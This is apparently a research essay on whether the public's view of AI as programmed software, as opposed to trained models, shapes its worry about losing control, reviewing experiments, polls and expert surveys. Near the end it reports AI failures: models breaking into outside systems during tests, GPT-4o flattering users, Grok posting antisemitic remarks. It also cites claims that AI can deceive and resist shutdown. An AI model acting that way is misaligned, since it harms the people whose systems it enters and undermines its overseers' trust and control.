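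AI safety writers would predict the gap between "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". But their theory does not explain why "robot" scored as high as "computer program", since films have taught people to imagine robots turning on their makers. Computers and robots were the two easiest things to picture, so perhaps people find it easier to imagine controlling something they can see and unplug. That can't be why a program seemed controllable, because people found it no easier to picture than artificial intelligence. They found programs much more familiar, however, and familiar things may feel controllable whatever people believe about who wrote the rules.

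Langer and colleagues compared each term only with "artificial intelligence". Comparing "computer program" with "machine learning", the usual name for the methods that produce trained models, is more relevant to the software view. Their ratings differed by 0.53 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance given about 40 people per term and the spread of their answers. However, many of the people who rated machine learning may not have known what it was. Machine learning is also a technique, and it is unclear what controlling a technique would mean.

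A third statement about control, that the thing "acts independently", did not fit well with the other two, so the researchers left it out of the score. They report that including it would not have changed their conclusions much. Some people may think a machine can act independently and still be under human control. If so, questions about control and independence will give different impressions of how worried the public is.

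Participants rated a "computer program" about as capable as "artificial intelligence" (4.10 and 4.01). They also judged whether the machine would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the term used made no detectable difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing a machine directly with a person may have led people to think of every term as "not a human". Still, if the word "program" reassures people, it seems to reassure them about control rather than lower their expectations of what the machine can do.

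### The same names at work

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues asked 622 people to read about an employee called Chris and a decision made by either a human manager or a system described by one of six terms. In one version, the manager or system assigned Chris to check parts of a factory's machinery. In the other, it judged his work in a call centre from the content and tone of his calls. People then rated from 1 to 7 how fair this was to Chris and how much they trusted the result.

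"Computer program" did not score significantly higher than "artificial intelligence" on either question. When the system judged Chris's calls, the average trust rating was 2.66 for "computer program", 2.48 for "artificial intelligence" and 3.67 for "sophisticated statistical model". But "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest trust rating of the six names when the system assigned maintenance work in the factory, so no name was the most trusted for both jobs. The job affected trust far more than the name did, with "artificial intelligence" rated 4.94 for assigning maintenance work.

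A word that made a machine sound more controllable in the first experiment had no clear effect on trust in the second. Each group had only 40 to 48 people, so the second experiment could easily have missed a real difference of half a point. Everyone also read that the system decided "autonomously without human intervention", which may have cancelled out what the names suggested about control. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when people know more about a system.

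Both experiments took place before ChatGPT's release, when people did not yet associate "artificial intelligence" with chatbots. They were about systems that make a single kind of decision, and nobody asked participants whether such a system might one day escape human control.

### A five-minute explanation

In November 2024, researchers showed American adults without specialist knowledge of AI one of three short videos about large language models, or no video. There were 470 participants. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* describes the videos:

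- The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, over and over.
- The tool video listed uses for the models and gave advice on writing requests.
- The companion video presented the models as friends who care about the user.

All three videos said that earlier chatbots had followed strict rules and that current ones learn from huge amounts of text, so the experiment did not compare descriptions of a programmed system and a trained one. But comparing people who watched the machine video with people who watched no video shows the effect of hearing a correct account of how a trained model works.

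Afterwards, all participants rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the ratings. Its viewers averaged 5.00 for capacities such as reasoning and remembering, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. For a set of capacities that included emotions, intentions and free will, they averaged 2.15, compared with 1.62. The machine video had no clear effect on these beliefs.

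The machine video changed how people felt about language models. On a seven-point scale, its viewers rated their overall feelings at 4.98, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Their trust in a model's answers fell between that of the tool group (4.77) and the companion group (4.31), but only the difference between those two groups was clear.

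AI safety writers generally hope that learning how trained models work will make people more wary of them. In this experiment, people who had just learned this liked the models more and felt better able to direct them. The machine video did not mention what worries those writers, which is that developers struggle to find out why a model misbehaves and that a repair may not hold. It ended by calling language models "computer programs". The study also included no questions about danger, so the viewers may have been as worried as everyone else about what later systems might do. But the result suggests that telling people a model learns from data is not enough to alarm them.

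In a second experiment, in August 2025, 604 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a made-up model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and later mentioned a complete ban on diving there. Participants accepted Theta's answers about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen. They accepted 85 per cent of the consistent answers and 62 per cent of the contradictory ones. The gap was widest among those who had seen the machine video, who accepted 87 and 57 per cent respectively.

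Explaining the mechanism may therefore make people check a model's answers more carefully without making them dislike or fear it. This checking helps protect them from wrong answers, but it is quite different from concern about losing control of AI.

The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities in this new sample. Among people who watched it, those who worked through Theta's questions before giving their ratings rated language models lower on reasoning and memory than those who gave their ratings first. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, but if it is real, spending a few minutes looking at a model's answers can undo part of the video's effect.

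Some people may find training reassuring because it makes them think of a teacher. *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems* (2021) reports that, among 35 people who took part in the pretend training of an AI system, the type of training affected how comfortable they felt with the system and how well they expected it to handle cases it had not seen. About half chose the high-precision system for which they had actively labelled examples as the most trustworthy. Taking part may not fully explain that choice, because the system was also highly precise. Confidence about unseen cases is also risky, as the fish recipes showed.

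### Making the case for danger

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants people to hear what the machine video left out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that building an AI far more capable than people would lead to human extinction. One of its central messages is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", which fairly describes trained models and directly contradicts the belief that AI follows written rules.

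In March 2026 Soares presented the book's case to an audience at Harvard in a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and audience members also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the opinions of 89 people before and after the event. Respondents were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies could carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent.

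If each answer counts as the middle of its range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not move. The median answer rose a full range, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, which exaggerates how persuasive the event was.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This would be expected if newcomers learned something important from the argument. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who were surprised by the talk might well have decided that they had known very little beforehand.

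The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and it was already very worried. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters asked the same question in a 2023 poll. The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People may also have felt expected to be more worried afterwards, although their answers were anonymous. The main speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. The survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can move some newcomers, at least immediately afterwards.

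It can't show which part of the argument persuaded them. Someone might have raised their estimate because they learned that AI systems are grown, or because Soares spoke well and seemed certain. No published experiment appears to test "grown, not crafted" on its own, though this would be easy to do.

Written arguments have also had a modest effect. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, an older test on the blog's readers, people read essays about the dangers of AI and rated their concern from 1 to 10. Average concern rose by half a point. These readers were probably more patient than most, since 70 per cent said they had finished everything they were given. Many people would not read a long essay on AI risk.

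A short warning is more practical. In the experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to see either a general warning or no warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. In one experiment, a third group also learned what this chatbot was trying to achieve. The researchers measured people's opinions and general trust in AI before and after the conversation. The same design would work for a two-sentence message about how AI systems come to behave as they do, although a chatbot that argues for a political position is a different danger from one that nobody can stop.

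### Which warnings people say would move them

Campaigners have a more basic problem if people don't want to hear about extinction at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages covered children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction or a similar catastrophe). Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

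Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press for regulation, conclude that campaigns should start with harms people can already picture in their own lives.

This method ranks the messages against each other, so someone who found all 18 alarming would still have had to call one in every set the least compelling. People already sure that AI could be catastrophic may also doubt that a petition would help. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The test measured what people thought would get them to act. That is a poor guide to what they believe, and it does not show that any message changed their beliefs.

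Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weak response to existential risk: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that no experiment has directly confirmed these explanations for AI, but they are plausible alternatives to the explanation that people see AI as ordinary software. Someone might know that nobody wrote ChatGPT's behaviour and still prefer not to think about the end of the world, and correcting their beliefs about AI would not make the subject less unpleasant.

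None of the six themes was about how AI works, so the results are little evidence of whether explaining it would help. But they are a reason for campaigners to test such an explanation before relying on it.

### The missing comparison

No published randomised experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that programmers wrote an AI system's behaviour, rather than that it came from training, changes their views on loss of control. A campaign group or company may have run one privately, and a published one could have gone unnoticed because the field is growing fast.

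*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a study that comes close to testing whether attitudes to AI risk change when a system is described as trained rather than programmed. People answered relevant questions before and after reading a packet of short texts about AI, covering the loss of human control, the effectiveness of safety testing and who is responsible when AI causes harm. But the study was about anthropomorphism, and how human a description sounds is separate from whether the system was programmed or trained. A writer can say that a rule-based program "wants" to win at chess, or describe a trained model without using human terms.

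Another experiment, described in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), told some people that AI can be hard to understand. Its texts covered the use of AI in tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. All the versions about AI mentioned its benefits, and one added a paragraph on how opaque its decisions are. The researchers expected that paragraph to lower people's sense of control, but it also raised concerns about data privacy, which could lower it for a different reason. Control also had a different meaning here. A person can feel powerless against a tax office whose software follows written rules exactly, as the subpostmasters did against the Post Office.

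The missing experiment would not be hard to run, and it could use only true statements. One group could read that engineers wrote the code that trains and runs a chatbot, and another that an automatic procedure set the billions of numbers its answers depend on. A third group would read neither text, so that researchers could tell which one had changed people's minds. Everyone would then say how worried they were about AI and answer separate questions about whether engineers could repair a fault for good and whether people could always switch the system off. If the first text made people more confident about repair but no less worried, for example, the claim would fail at its last step, from confidence to reduced worry.

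"Training" makes people think of dogs and new employees, so the second text might make the chatbot sound more human, and the researchers would have to measure that as well. They would also have to check what people understood from the texts, because some might read about an automatic procedure and conclude that programmers must have written its rules.

The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the texts have. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly 16/d² people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Langer and colleagues found a gap in controllability of about 0.6 standard deviations between "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", which would take about 44 people per group to detect. Worry about catastrophe may well be harder to shift than a rating of a single word. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would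 take about 400 people per group, and more if researchers questioned the same people again a month later and some did not reply.

People who read about training might not worry more than people who read about programming. The machine video made people feel warmer towards language models, and people who took part in mock training seem to have found some of it reassuring. If the training group worried less, explaining how AI really works could make the public more relaxed about it, unless the explanation also covered what can go wrong.

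## Whether people who see AI as software worry less

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. AI safety writers use the belief that AI is ordinary software to explain why some people are unconcerned by such warnings, so it helps to know what reasons those people give.

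Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons 342 Americans gave for disagreeing with that statement. An earlier survey by the research organisation had found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The organisation then asked another 1,101 Americans, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed and why. One researcher sorted the comments of those who disagreed into themes, and a second checked the sorting.

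| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |

The percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, and one comment could count under several themes. About 30 people said that people would control AI, less than 3 per cent of everyone who took part. The researchers did not weight this sample, and half of those who disagreed were aged 30 or younger, so the counts do not represent the whole country.

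The control group is small, but some people in it drew, without prompting, the conclusion that AI safety writers attribute to the public. Rethink Priorities printed ten of their comments, and five mention programming. One person wrote of AI, "It will only do as programed." Another thought it should be easy to program AI to act responsibly. A third said they didn't fully understand AI, but couldn't see why nobody could just shut off the computer it was running on. Two of the ten relied instead on regulation or careful handling, which someone who understands model weights might also trust.

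The count of 30 may be too low because the researchers counted only what people wrote. Someone who wrote that AI would not cause extinction, without saying why, might have been thinking of programmers and off switches or of something else.

The figure may also overstate how many people the software view reassures. David Moss, who wrote up the study, warns that people often do not know why they hold an opinion and produce a reason when asked. They might also have several reasons and keep the opinion after losing one. One respondent, for example, argued both that AI could not take over the world without a physical presence and that companies clearly control exactly what AI does, since they filter out illegal and sexual content.

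Some people took comfort from AI's faults. One could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably, and concluded that dangerous AI was not close. Another expected hallucinations to keep AI out of any position where it could cause extinction. This is almost the reverse of the repair belief, because these people would lose their reason for feeling safe if engineers fixed the faults.

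All these comments date from 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for less than a year. One person dismissed the danger because AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". AI agents have since broken into another company's systems during a test, so people who disagree with the statement today may well give different reasons.

### Concern in the national polls

In Searchlight's August 2025 poll, which also included the questions on how chatbots work, 67 per cent of adults feared too little regulation of AI, 32 per cent named loss of control as a worry and 12 per cent named human extinction.

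Concern was also high in a later telephone poll of 1,397 American adults, conducted in March 2026 for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eighty per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 74 per cent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Fifty-five per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent a year earlier.

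Researchers from Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026 and found that half described themselves as worried about AI. According to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the population.

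Little of this concern is clearly about losing control of AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 57 per cent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked those people for their main reason, 27 per cent said AI would erode human abilities and relationships, and 18 per cent said it would make accurate information harder to recognise. Another reason, given by 17 per cent of them, or about a tenth of all adults, was people's ability to control AI. Even concern about control can mean several things. The man Pew quotes on the subject expected governments to regulate AI too slowly, and did not mention AI resisting being switched off.

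People who believe that programmers write an AI's rules can still worry about the programmers. Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Five per cent said yes, 47 per cent said no, and most of the rest did not know enough to say.

### What the totals leave open

In Searchlight's poll, 33 per cent of adults thought programmers had written down rules for AI to follow, and 32 per cent named loss of control as a worry. These could be almost exactly the same people, or two groups with no members in common. Here are three ways in which 100 adults could produce those totals:

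| | Of the 33 who say programmers wrote rules, number who name loss of control | Of the other 67, number who name it |
|---|---|---|
| Believers in written rules worry less | 3 (9%) | 29 (43%) |
| The belief makes no difference | 11 (33%) | 21 (31%) |
| Believers in written rules worry more | 20 (61%) | 12 (18%) |

Only the first row fits the claim, but the poll's two headline figures would be the same in all three cases. Finding out which case is closest to the truth requires counting how many respondents gave both answers. Someone with some knowledge of statistics could do this in an afternoon with Searchlight's dataset, but no published analysis appears to have done so. After allowing for weighting, a gap of more than about six percentage points between the two groups would be unlikely to be due to chance. Even a large gap would not show that the belief caused the difference in worry,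 but the comparison would test the claim more directly than any poll result published so far.

Only 6 per cent of adults told Pew that AI's risks to society were low. Even if all of them believed that programmers write AI's rules, they would make up less than a fifth of the 33 per cent who hold that belief. Most people who hold it must therefore rate the risks as medium or high, or be unsure. These figures come from two different polls, but the samples would have to differ enormously to overturn this result.

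Seeing AI as software therefore does not lead most people to think it is safe. It may still reduce their worry, or keep it focused on subjects such as jobs and fake videos. Pew's sample included too few people who rated the risks as low for it to analyse their reasons.

### Knowledge and concern in the same people

Some polls do compare how much individuals know about AI with how concerned they are. Quinnipiac asked people how much they felt they knew about AI:

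| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not so concerned | Not concerned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 29% | 11% | 10% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 10% | 5% |
| Just some | 35% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 39% | 11% | 15% |

People who felt they knew a great deal were the most likely to be very concerned. Age is unlikely to explain this, because young people claimed far more knowledge than old people but were about as likely to be very concerned (35 per cent of Generation Z and 39 per cent of baby boomers). Graduates and non-graduates were also about equally likely to be very concerned (39 and 38 per cent), although more graduates were at least somewhat concerned (86 against 77 per cent). Political party might explain some of the pattern, because Democrats were more concerned than Republicans and more likely to claim a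 great deal of knowledge.

The people who knew least were the calmest, which seems to support the AI safety writers, but they were also the least excited about AI. Fifty-four per cent of them were not excited at all, compared with 33 per cent of all adults. Someone who thinks of AI as reliable, well-understood software would presumably look forward to it at least a little, so many in this group may just not think about AI much, or may dislike it without fearing it.

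How informed people feel about AI is also a poor guide to how much they know, as the review of AI literacy tests found. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 per cent. Daily users averaged 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. Of these daily users, 48 per cent were worried about AI, about the same share as everyone else. The researchers do not report whether people with higher scores worried more.

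The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) compares people's concern about AI with their knowledge of what it can do. Pollsters for the institute, a campaign group, asked 2,000 American adults which of 16 abilities AI already had. They then described "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best people at almost all mental work, and asked which of its risks were good reasons not to develop it. Of the 24 per cent who got at least 12 answers right, 77 per cent said the risk that AI might become impossible to control was a good reason, and 79 per cent said the same of human extinction. Of the 15 per cent who got seven or fewer right, the figures were 52 and 48 per cent.

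These differences are large and concern the right kind of risk. However, low scorers were also less enthusiastic about some of the benefits, perhaps because they cared less about the whole subject or answered more carelessly. That can explain only part of the difference, because high scorers were on average 8 percentage points more likely than low scorers to see each of the poll's six benefits of superhuman AI as a good reason to develop it, but 25 points more likely to see each of the six risks as a good reason not to.

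The test itself is a bigger problem. The institute marks it correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a person who has read alarming news about AI gets two more answers right. The test therefore partly measures whether people have heard about the dangers, and those who have would naturally be more worried. The pollsters did not ask who or what determines an AI system's behaviour. The high scorers were also better educated, richer and older than the low scorers, and 47 per cent of the high scorers were aged 55 or over.

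Of all the groups the pollsters compared, people who worked in AI or machine learning were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 39 per cent of people with low test scores. Presumably most people who work in machine learning know that AI systems learn from data. But they may also earn their living from AI, which could affect their views regardless of what they know about it.

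### Magic rather than software

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, which at first seems to support the claim. In one study, students with lower scores on a 25-question test were more inclined to let a chatbot help with their written assignments. In another, people with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

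In a study of 1,000 people by Tully and colleagues, those who knew less about AI were slightly more willing to use it, but also more afraid of it. They also thought it less capable. The study measured knowledge with a 17-question test and asked several sets of questions about attitudes. The questions about fear covered whether AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or cost them their humanity or their ability to connect with each other.

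The test score was only weakly related to fear, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation. Each additional correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a scale from 1 to 7, so a person with five fewer correct answers would on average be about half a point more fearful. Even so, people with lower scores tended to be more fearful, which is the opposite of what AI safety writers would expect if ignorance made people calm.

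It is also in the opposite direction from the Future of Life Institute's result. The two tests covered different knowledge, and the questions about attitudes also differed. Someone who knows little about AI might have a vague fear that it will turn on people, yet hesitate when a pollster asks whether a specific danger justifies stopping a specific technology. Whatever the explanation, it makes little sense to discuss how "knowing about AI" affects worry without specifying what people know.

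Tully and colleagues also found that people who knew less about AI agreed more with statements likening it to magic or wizardry, such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and felt more awe when they thought about it. The researchers argue that this awe makes them keen to use AI. The link between knowing less and being keener weakened when the job did not seem to need human qualities such as a sense of humour, and in one study it reversed, with people who knew more being keener.

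The least informed people in these studies felt awe at AI, which people rarely feel at ordinary software such as a payroll system. They were not picturing AI as ordinary software with ordinary faults, so correcting that view would not help them. They resemble the interviewees who told Zhang and colleagues that ChatGPT worked by some kind of magic. The software view may be more common among people who know a bit more, enough to have learned that programmers write rules for computers, but Tully and colleagues did not ask about that.

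The researchers also asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose people who knew more about AI, but that group was generally less willing to use it. AI safety writers also rely on an intuition about how ignorance affects people's attitudes, and it may be no more reliable than the executives' intuition.

### Experts who call AI a tool

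Another way to examine the claim is to survey people who certainly do not think programmers write an AI system's behaviour by hand. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had taken postgraduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference.

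Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements. These were the shares who agreed with some of them:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
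| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

People who thought AIs could always be turned off were also more likely to think that future AIs would be tools, to think that others overstated the risks, and to want very advanced AI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. The opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines a belief that AIs would have drives for self-preservation with concern about catastrophe.

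The correlations would look much the same whether experts were split into two camps, as the names suggest, or had opinions spread evenly between the two views. Academics made up two thirds of the respondents whose jobs Field reports, and their average answers were close to the middle of the scale on whether AIs would be tools and whether people overstate the risks. Field also says that people with the tool view see AI as comparable to other software, though none of the nine statements mentions software.

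These experts know that AI systems are trained, yet more than a third of them expect future AIs to be tools or think people can always turn them off. One reason is that "tool" describes a thing's purpose rather than how people made it. The hospital program meant to predict sepsis, for example, was a trained model that nobody thought had goals of its own. One of Field's respondents argued that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own, which is a claim about what training produces and doesn't assume that anyone wrote rules for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also call AI a tool, though they reject the belief that programmers write its behaviour by hand.

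So among experts, at least, the belief that AI can be switched off does not depend on the belief that it follows written rules. The public may reason differently. Someone who has never heard of model weights may feel safe because they think of AI as a program, while a machine learning engineer may feel just as safe for other reasons.

Field's figures also show that some people who believed in the off switch still took the danger seriously. If 35 per cent thought AIs could always be turned off and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 12 per cent, or about a third of those who believed in the off switch, must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of criminals or armies using AI, which an off switch controlled by the owner would not prevent.

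### Whether studying safety makes experts worry

Field argues that many experts doubt the risks because they do not know the research on AI safety. Respondents rated how well they knew several terms, including "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who rated themselves as knowing this term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that AIs can always be turned off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

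About 23 per cent of respondents knew the term that well, which is some 26 people if everyone answered, so the 15 per cent who agreed that AIs can always be turned off were only about four people. The group who knew the term probably included the professional AI safety researchers. Their average scores are consistent with there being only seven of them, none of whom can have agreed. If all seven knew the term, as seems likely, leaving them out would raise the figure from 15 to about 21 per cent. The remaining gap of 20 points could then be due to chance.

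Even a solid gap would not show that learning about scalable oversight changed anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the subject is nonsense. The term "scalable oversight" also comes from people who think supervising advanced AI will be difficult, so anyone who studies it also encounters their arguments.

Field tried to test directly whether reading affects concern by randomly assigning each respondent one of four passages. One, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI will pursue goals other than people's own. Two others were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the passages had similar effects. The study found no clear evidence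 that a short reading makes sceptical experts worried, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The most concerned respondents, however, seem to have been slightly less familiar with the technical concepts of machine learning itself, such as Markov random fields, a way of representing how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Field suggests that this is because they think more about future systems than about present ones. The result does not fit well with the expectation that a better grasp of how AI works leads to more worry.

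These findings come from a small and possibly unusual group. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimates that 10 per cent replied. Experts who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to answer a survey about it, in which case experts in general are less worried than these figures suggest. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the project.

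### Other reasons for not worrying

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement in Rethink Priorities' study was that other problems matter more, which does not depend on any belief about how AI works. The statement's mention of pandemics and nuclear war prompted this answer. One respondent thought it a little extreme to compare AI with nuclear war, and another thought that AI was a real concern but not on that scale. Respondents often mentioned climate change, which may explain why those younger than the median age cited other priorities more than older people did (43 against 28 per cent). These people disagreed about how AI ranks against other problems, and some of them might have supported strict laws on AI if a pollster had asked about AI alone.

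The belief that advanced AI is far off also explains a good deal of the lack of worry, and some experts share it. Field asked experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. One member of the public told Rethink Priorities that they had written a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and that nothing had happened in the 39 years since. Someone could reasonably worry less after a failed prediction like this, whatever they believe about who writes an AI's rules.

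In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 23 per cent of adults thought something, such as government action or the limits of the technology, would prevent superhuman AI. The figure was 31 per cent among people with low test scores and 15 per cent among those with high scores. This may partly explain why low scorers were less concerned.

If people are calm because they think the danger is far off, their concern should rise as AI improves, even if they learn nothing about how it works. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 51 per cent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen by 11 points in a year. These results fit that explanation, but the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 14 points over the same period, so people may have been thinking about work rather than about losing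 control of AI.

Quinnipiac also found that 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Apparently people can accept that a danger is real and still not feel that it applies to them. Explaining how trained models work would do little to change that.

Political loyalty can also change attitudes to AI quickly. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans did. Changes in what each group knew about how AI works are unlikely to explain this reversal. Confidence that AI will serve the public differs from confidence that people can stop it, but both could follow the same political cues.

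People who see AI as software may worry less because they have a general belief that humans will always be in charge. This explanation is the hardest to separate from the software view. One person told Rethink Priorities that "AI will always rely on humans," without mentioning programs. Someone with this belief might say that AI only does what programmers tell it to do because that is a familiar way to defend the belief. In that case, the software view is a result of feeling safe, and correcting it would change the person's argument without making them feel less safe.

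An interviewer could try to tell the two apart by explaining that nobody writes a chatbot's behaviour by hand, and then repeating the question about extinction. Someone who relied on the software view should become less sure, while someone with the deeper conviction would probably give another reason, such as the off switch or AI's lack of a body, and stay just as calm. Rethink Priorities suggested in 2023 that researchers find out whether correcting such misunderstandings reduces people's opposition, or whether their views are more deep-seated.

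## How companies explain AI failures to the public

One person who told Rethink Priorities why they were not alarmed argued that companies clearly control exactly what AI does. When a chatbot fails in public, its maker has to explain why that control failed, and some users may never read any other explanation of how such systems go wrong.

A company can identify a real coding error and still leave much of an AI failure unexplained. Correcting the error might have prevented the failure, but a different model might also have done no harm despite the same error. In that case, the original model's training also contributed to the failure.

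| Failure | Cause the company named | Repair it announced | Signs of a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered its users (OpenAI, April 2025) | Changes to training that combined badly | Return to the earlier version, new tests | Too early to tell when OpenAI reported |
| Grok posted antisemitic remarks (xAI, July 2025) | A code update that brought back old instructions | Removal of the old code | Too early to tell when xAI apologised |
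| Gemini called itself a failure (Google, summer 2025) | An "infinite looping bug" | A fix in progress | Later tests drew harsh self-criticism from Gemini |
| Claude models broke into outside systems (Anthropic, disclosed July 2026) | A misconfigured test, and later the models' behaviour as well | Sealed tests, monitoring, changes to training | Newer models did similar things less often in simulations |
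| A Meta model broke into another company's system (disclosed August 2026) | A misconfigured test | An investigation | Too early to tell when Meta reported |

### Old instructions in Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and made sweeping remarks about people with Jewish surnames (The Hill, *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*). In its first statement, xAI promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and talked about training and updating the model (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025).

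A few days later xAI traced the trouble to a different cause, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update accidentally added outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. It was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new instructions.

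xAI's account is much like Microsoft's account of its leap-day outage. Both give the time of the fault, its location in the code and the correction. If xAI's account is accurate, the update was correctly called a "bug", and deleting the old instructions is a proper patch.

But xAI also claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update was separate from the model, but the claim is misleading about the posts, because the instructions were only text and a trained model turned them into praise of Hitler. xAI wrote that the old code had made Grok "susceptible" to extremist posts by users, but how susceptible a model is to such posts depends partly on its training. Musk also criticized the model, writing on X that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

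xAI's code update and the model's training probably both contributed to the failure. Researchers could test how much the training mattered by giving other companies' models the same instructions and extremist posts. If most of those models declined to join in, the code update would not fully explain the failure.

### Flattery that passed the tests

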